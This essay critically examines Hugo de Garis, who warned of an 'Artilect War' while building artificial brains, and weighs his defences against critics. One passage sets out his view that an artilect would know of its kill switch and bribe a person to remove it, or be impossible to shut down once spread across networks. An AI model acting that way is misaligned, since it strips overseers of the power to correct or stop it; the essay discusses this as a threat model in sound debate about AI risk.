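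He also compares himself, more or less openly, to the physicist Leo Szilard. Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, helped persuade the American government to work on a bomb, and in 1945 petitioned against dropping it on Japan without first offering terms of surrender. De Garis writes that brain builders with Szilard's mix of technical and political talent should see the consequences of their work early, and he claims the same mix for himself. He complains that too many nuclear physicists had doubts only after the bombs had fallen. He did better in that respect, since he was writing about the danger in 1989.

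But Szilard had a defensive reason to hurry, because he feared Germany would build the bomb first. De Garis doesn't argue that artilects will be safer if he builds them instead of someone else. He says nobody can predict how an evolved artilect will behave, whoever evolves it. He works on artilects because he wants them to exist, and he says so at the start of his tortured reply: "ultimately I'm a Cosmist." His other reasons matter because they might persuade someone who doesn't share that desire.

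### Useful now, dangerous later

In his February 2001 essay, de Garis says that artificial brains will be "far too useful to be suppressed" for the next 30 years or so, because they will clean houses, teach children and help experts make decisions. That is a good reason to build household robots, but one of his readers pointed out that it isn't a reason to build artilects. The reader suggested that engineers keep the powerful tools but stop just short of artilects and never make a self-aware machine, so that humanity would get most of the benefits with much less risk. De Garis's reply shows that usefulness isn't what motivates him. He said that the reader obviously had no Cosmist sympathies, and listed the attractions of artilects, beginning with "the religious pull to create godlike creatures".

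It also makes stopping later more difficult, since de Garis himself expects the industry's owners to defend it. In the manuscript, he expects the industry to be worth about a trillion dollars a year within 20 years. In the essay, from about the same time, he expects hundreds of trillions, several times what the world economy then produced. Even at the lower figure, every useful robot sold during the safe decades would strengthen the people who would later resist a ban. The benefits might outweigh that effect, but he leaves it out when he defends his work.

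One of de Garis's defences is that the danger was decades away. In 2001 he thought it would take at least 50 years even to begin making real achievements in artificial brains, and he expected to die peacefully in his bed before the war. But elsewhere in the manuscript he says that the first artificial brains are "not too many years into the future" and that they will probably be babysitting within 20 years. He tends to give the long estimate when he defends his work or his theory, and the short one when he describes his plans or explains why the public should worry.

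Forecasters still disagree about when machines will outperform people at nearly everything. De Garis's guess was quite good if this happens around the middle of the century, but wrong by more than 20 years if it happens in the next few years. In that case, he may see such machines in his early eighties.

De Garis can't fairly be blamed for not knowing in 2001 how fast machine intelligence would rise. But he knew then that his estimate was uncertain, because he said brain builders should warn the public early in case intelligence rose faster than they expected. An estimate too uncertain to justify keeping quiet could not justify continuing his work either.

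Even if superintelligent machines are far off, that can only postpone the problem. De Garis says humanity should be ready to decide once machines threaten to become much smarter than people. Someone who says "not yet" usually has a stopping point in mind, but he doesn't name one for himself.

### Offering a choice about something inevitable

De Garis's most appealing defence is that his warnings let humanity decide. In the February 2001 essay, he wants people to have the chance to "nip the rise of the 21st century artilect in the bud", but a few paragraphs later he says this rise will "probably be inevitable".

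De Garis can consistently offer humanity a choice about building artilects and be confident that it will choose to build them. In 2008 he wrote that building them will be "inevitable, because we will choose to do it". A child offered ice cream or cabbage still chooses, even if you are certain of the answer. But if artilects will exist because people choose to build them, de Garis is one of those people, so he can't use this kind of inevitability as an excuse.

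De Garis might say that others would build artilects without him. He writes that others will succeed if he fails, although his point there is that his warning doesn't depend on whether his own machine works. In his reply to the charge of hypocrisy, he adds that brain building will not stop unless Terrans create a police state capable of searching the homes of suspected Cosmists. He may well be right, in which case his resignation could not have prevented artilects, but the Cosmist dream didn't need him either. If his work did make a difference, as he implies when he calls himself "the planet's pioneering brain builder", then stopping would have allowed more time for the debate he wanted. Neither possibility gives someone who cares about the choice a reason to keep building.

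De Garis also favors a particular result. In the manuscript he says that his "ultimate goal" is for humanity, or at least a portion of it, to go Cosmist and succeed in building artilects. That portion could be a minority, in which case everyone else would risk extermination without having agreed to it. De Garis understands this objection, since in the 2008 paper he has the Terrans call the Cosmists "supremely selfish" for that reason. His goal is hard to reconcile with his wish to let most human beings decide.

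The most damaging evidence is de Garis's reply to a former reporter who warned him that too many horror stories might lead to a ban on his research. He thanked the reporter for the good advice and wrote that he bends with the wind, like a reed, "so that my work continues". If public opinion became too negative, he would "tone down a bit - perhaps". But if he issues warnings so that people can stop the work, hostile public opinion means the warnings are working. In his favour, he said "perhaps", admitted that he wasn't sure what he should be doing, and published the exchange himself. He also kept warning people for many years afterwards. Still, at least in this answer, he put the survival of his project ahead of the public's freedom to end it.

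### How much is there to feel guilty about?

De Garis's fear of becoming the "father of gigadeath" depends on his research working. CAM-Brain never produced the promised brain, and according to the Transhumanism Wiki's article *Hugo de Garis*, it never produced a working robot controller either. The article also quotes the neural network researcher Igor Aleksander, who rejected the idea that the puzzles of the brain remained unsolved merely because existing models were too small.

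De Garis helped start the field of evolvable hardware, which has its own conferences and journals. But engineers make today's leading AI systems by training very large networks, adjusting their connections a little at a time, mostly on mass-produced chips. These systems did not grow out of evolved modules in a grid of cells, so if they lead to a catastrophe, his machines will have had very little to do with it.

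That reduces his responsibility for the outcome, but it doesn't excuse the attempt. Someone who tries and fails to build a dangerous machine still has to explain why they thought the risk was acceptable. He wanted national brain-building projects worth billions of dollars, and lack of money and time held him back more than his doubts did.

Some critics thought de Garis had nothing to feel guilty about because the danger was imaginary. In *Why robots won't rule the world*, the AI researcher Chris Malcolm (2000) called the idea that machines would supersede people "silly" and was surprised that so many well-educated people took it seriously. The Transhumanism Wiki quotes him as describing de Garis's scenario as "entertaining science fiction horror stories". If Malcolm is right, de Garis need not feel guilty, but his warnings are worthless. The idea was easier to dismiss in 2000, when no computer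 could hold a sensible conversation, than it is now. Someone can also accept that machines may overtake people and still doubt that this will cause a world war.

The same article lists Kevin Warwick among the critics because he called the scenario a "hellish nightmare", like something from the Terminator films. De Garis agrees that the scenario would be horrible, and Warwick's comment isn't a claim that it is unlikely. The films are also a poor comparison for the Artilect War. In *How AI Kills with Professor Hugo de Garis*, Bruno Bayley's interview for Vice during de Garis's years at Xiamen, de Garis rejected "the Terminator scenario" of humans against machines. Bayley then asked whether he wasn't making an artificial brain himself. De Garis said "Yes" and went straight on to what humanity should do.

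### A performance for the cameras?

Eliezer Yudkowsky (2000) replied angrily to Moss's post about the Discovery Channel film the same day, 22 June 2000. Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who later became one of the best-known people to warn that superintelligence could kill everyone, compared de Garis with Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, who had recently called for scientists to give up some dangerous technologies. Yudkowsky got the impression that "it's all just a game to them" and that they enjoyed acting concerned on television. He saw no sign that either man cared about preventing the disasters they predicted, and thought they had chosen their scenarios for drama.

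In the 1980s de Garis campaigned as a "masculist" against women who expected to live off their husbands' money. He called these women "fluffies" and the men who paid for them "robots", and says he appeared in the media more than 150 times. In the manuscript he writes that this taught him he could push "a new ideology to the media", and that the experience helps explain what he is doing now with Cosmism. Oddly, the ideology he says he is pushing is the one in favour of building artilects. He hoped for a Hollywood blockbuster, and he expected several hundred million people to see the Discovery Channel film, which included scenes at a First World War cemetery in Ypres.

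None of this makes him insincere. Anyone who wants the whole of humanity to debate something needs publicity, and de Garis argues that a film would reach the half of the population that doesn't read books. He also spent about a year trying to persuade the philosopher Peter Singer to write a book on "artilect ethics". Singer replied that he couldn't decide between the "total flake" and "genius ahead of his time" views of de Garis's ideas. De Garis printed this reply in his own manuscript, which a vain man probably wouldn't do, although a good showman might. In 2008 he appealed to philosophers again, at a conference of AI researchers. He kept discussing the subject for more than 30 years, including long after he had retired and had no laboratory to promote.

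Yudkowsky's complaint about prevention is harder to answer. Readers sent de Garis several proposals for controlling artilects, and he rejected them, often for good reasons. He thought a clever artilect would know about its kill switch and might bribe someone to remove it by offering, say, a cure for cancer. If the intelligence were spread across a network, people might not be able to switch it off without wrecking their economy. He also dismissed Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid robots to harm people, because engineers can't write such rules into evolved circuits they don't understand.

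But he had little to offer instead. The "artilect ethics" he proposed in 2008 would consider questions such as what rights artilects should have relative to humans, which wouldn't prevent a war. He admits that by evolving his networks he gave up "any hope of having a full understanding" of them. Someone determined to prevent an extermination might have looked for a slower method that produced machines they could understand, but De Garis thought no such method could cope with the complexity of a brain. He did examine eight ways for humanity to avoid catastrophe, and invited readers to send him better ones so that he could sleep. He wrote that one of the eight "might just be" what happens. In it, the Cosmists escape into space and build artilects, which then leave the solar system. Then he decided that the Terrans would catch them first. He cared enough to look for a way out, but he didn't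 change his own work.

### Does predicting the war make it more likely?

Two days later, on the same mailing list, the neuroscientist and transhumanist Anders Sandberg objected that de Garis was exaggerating the problem, and possibly worsening it, by setting up the conflict beforehand "in a very cartoonish manner". Sandberg gave him credit for at least trying to think ahead, and hoped for some reasoned debate.

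There is good evidence that de Garis's two-sided scenario is cartoonish. From the beginning he considered dividing humanity into three groups, but he says he chose two partly to keep the scenario simple. He has Terrans call Cosmists "speciecidal monsters" because they risk killing a species, and Cosmists call Terrans "deicidal monsters" because they refuse to let gods be born. The scenario puts people who might have argued about which machines to build, how fast and under whose control into one of two armies.

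His account of the war also suggests how predicting it could do harm. In it, the Cosmists arm because they have read the Terrans' arguments for striking first, and de Garis supplies those arguments himself. If both sides believe him, each has a reason to prepare for the other's attack, even if neither wants war.

In the manuscript, de Garis responds to this objection by accepting that raising the alarm might speed up a war, but he says it "is not certain that this would happen", and that humanity is more likely to survive a war than an extermination. In his opening chapter, though, he calls a major war "almost certain". He also compares how bad the two catastrophes are, but not how much his warnings change the chance of each.

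Suppose that the war would kill half of humanity and the artilects would kill everyone. If the warnings made the war ten percentage points more likely, they would have to make extermination five points less likely to offset the additional expected deaths among people then alive. De Garis thinks that the risk of extermination "may be remote". If it is 1%, no warning could reduce it by five points. He would do better to argue that extinction also prevents all future generations, so even a small reduction in the risk is worth a great deal. That argument is strong, but it supports the Terran case against building artilects.

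So far, the prophecy seems to have had little effect in either direction. In February 2001 he bet that the artilect debate would be on everyone's mind within a few years. It took much longer. People now argue fiercely about superintelligence, but hardly anyone calls themselves a Terran. Sandberg's worry was reasonable, but it depended on people listening to de Garis.

Moss (2000), in *Re: Hugo de Garis*, thought Sandberg was being too generous. He said the vision of a war didn't address the philosophical implications of AI, and he disliked the comparison of a more capable intelligence to nuclear weapons. He asked whether it could ever be legitimate to feel threatened by another person's capabilities. That is a fair question about people, because even a very clever person needs food, sleep and other people's help, and usually has some sympathy for them. De Garis fears a mind that may lack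 all of these limits and whose aims nobody can predict. Moss is right that intelligence alone is no reason to treat someone as a weapon, but his objection doesn't address the concern about unpredictable aims.

*Transhumanism's Dark Side* (Abbott, 2012) reports that the transhumanist writer Giulio Prisco was more hopeful about the Cosmists. He was confident that they would not start hostilities, because he thought humanity was becoming gentler and now treated most animals kindly. He imagined the Cosmists leaving for the stars and keeping an embassy on Earth for any Terrans who wanted to follow. Abbott replied that people cannot boast about their kindness to animals in an age with the largest meat industry in history, and that the last few centuries give plenty of reason to fear the champions of progress.

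Even if Prisco is right about who would shoot first, that wouldn't clear the Cosmists of blame. In de Garis's 2008 version, the Terrans attack because the Cosmists are about to build something that could kill everyone. The Cosmists would be imposing that risk on others even if they were gentle people who meant no harm.

### Contradiction and courage

Goertzel accepts that the contradiction is real but likes de Garis anyway. In his profile *Hugo de Garis*, he compares de Garis with Joy and the virtual reality pioneer Jaron Lanier, who both criticised technology while continuing to develop it. Their projects were only indirectly related to the dangers they described, whereas de Garis was working directly on the thing he feared, which made him "a seething, bubbling mass of contradictions". But Goertzel admired his courage in facing large moral questions while most of his colleagues worked on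 narrow problems and didn't concern themselves with the consequences.

De Garis's warnings about artilects could be right even though he was doing his best to build one, just as a doctor who smokes can be right about cigarettes. His involvement might even have helped, since he hoped his credibility as a brain builder would make people listen. But he didn't have to stay in the laboratory to be heard. When Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI, his resignation made people pay more attention to him.

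Goertzel's praise is fair in one respect. De Garis risked ridicule by talking about billions of deaths while applying for grants, when a more cautious man would have said nothing. Giving up work you love because you think it may be wrong takes a different kind of courage, which he didn't claim to have. He wrote that he would "just have to learn to live with this horrific moral dilemma".
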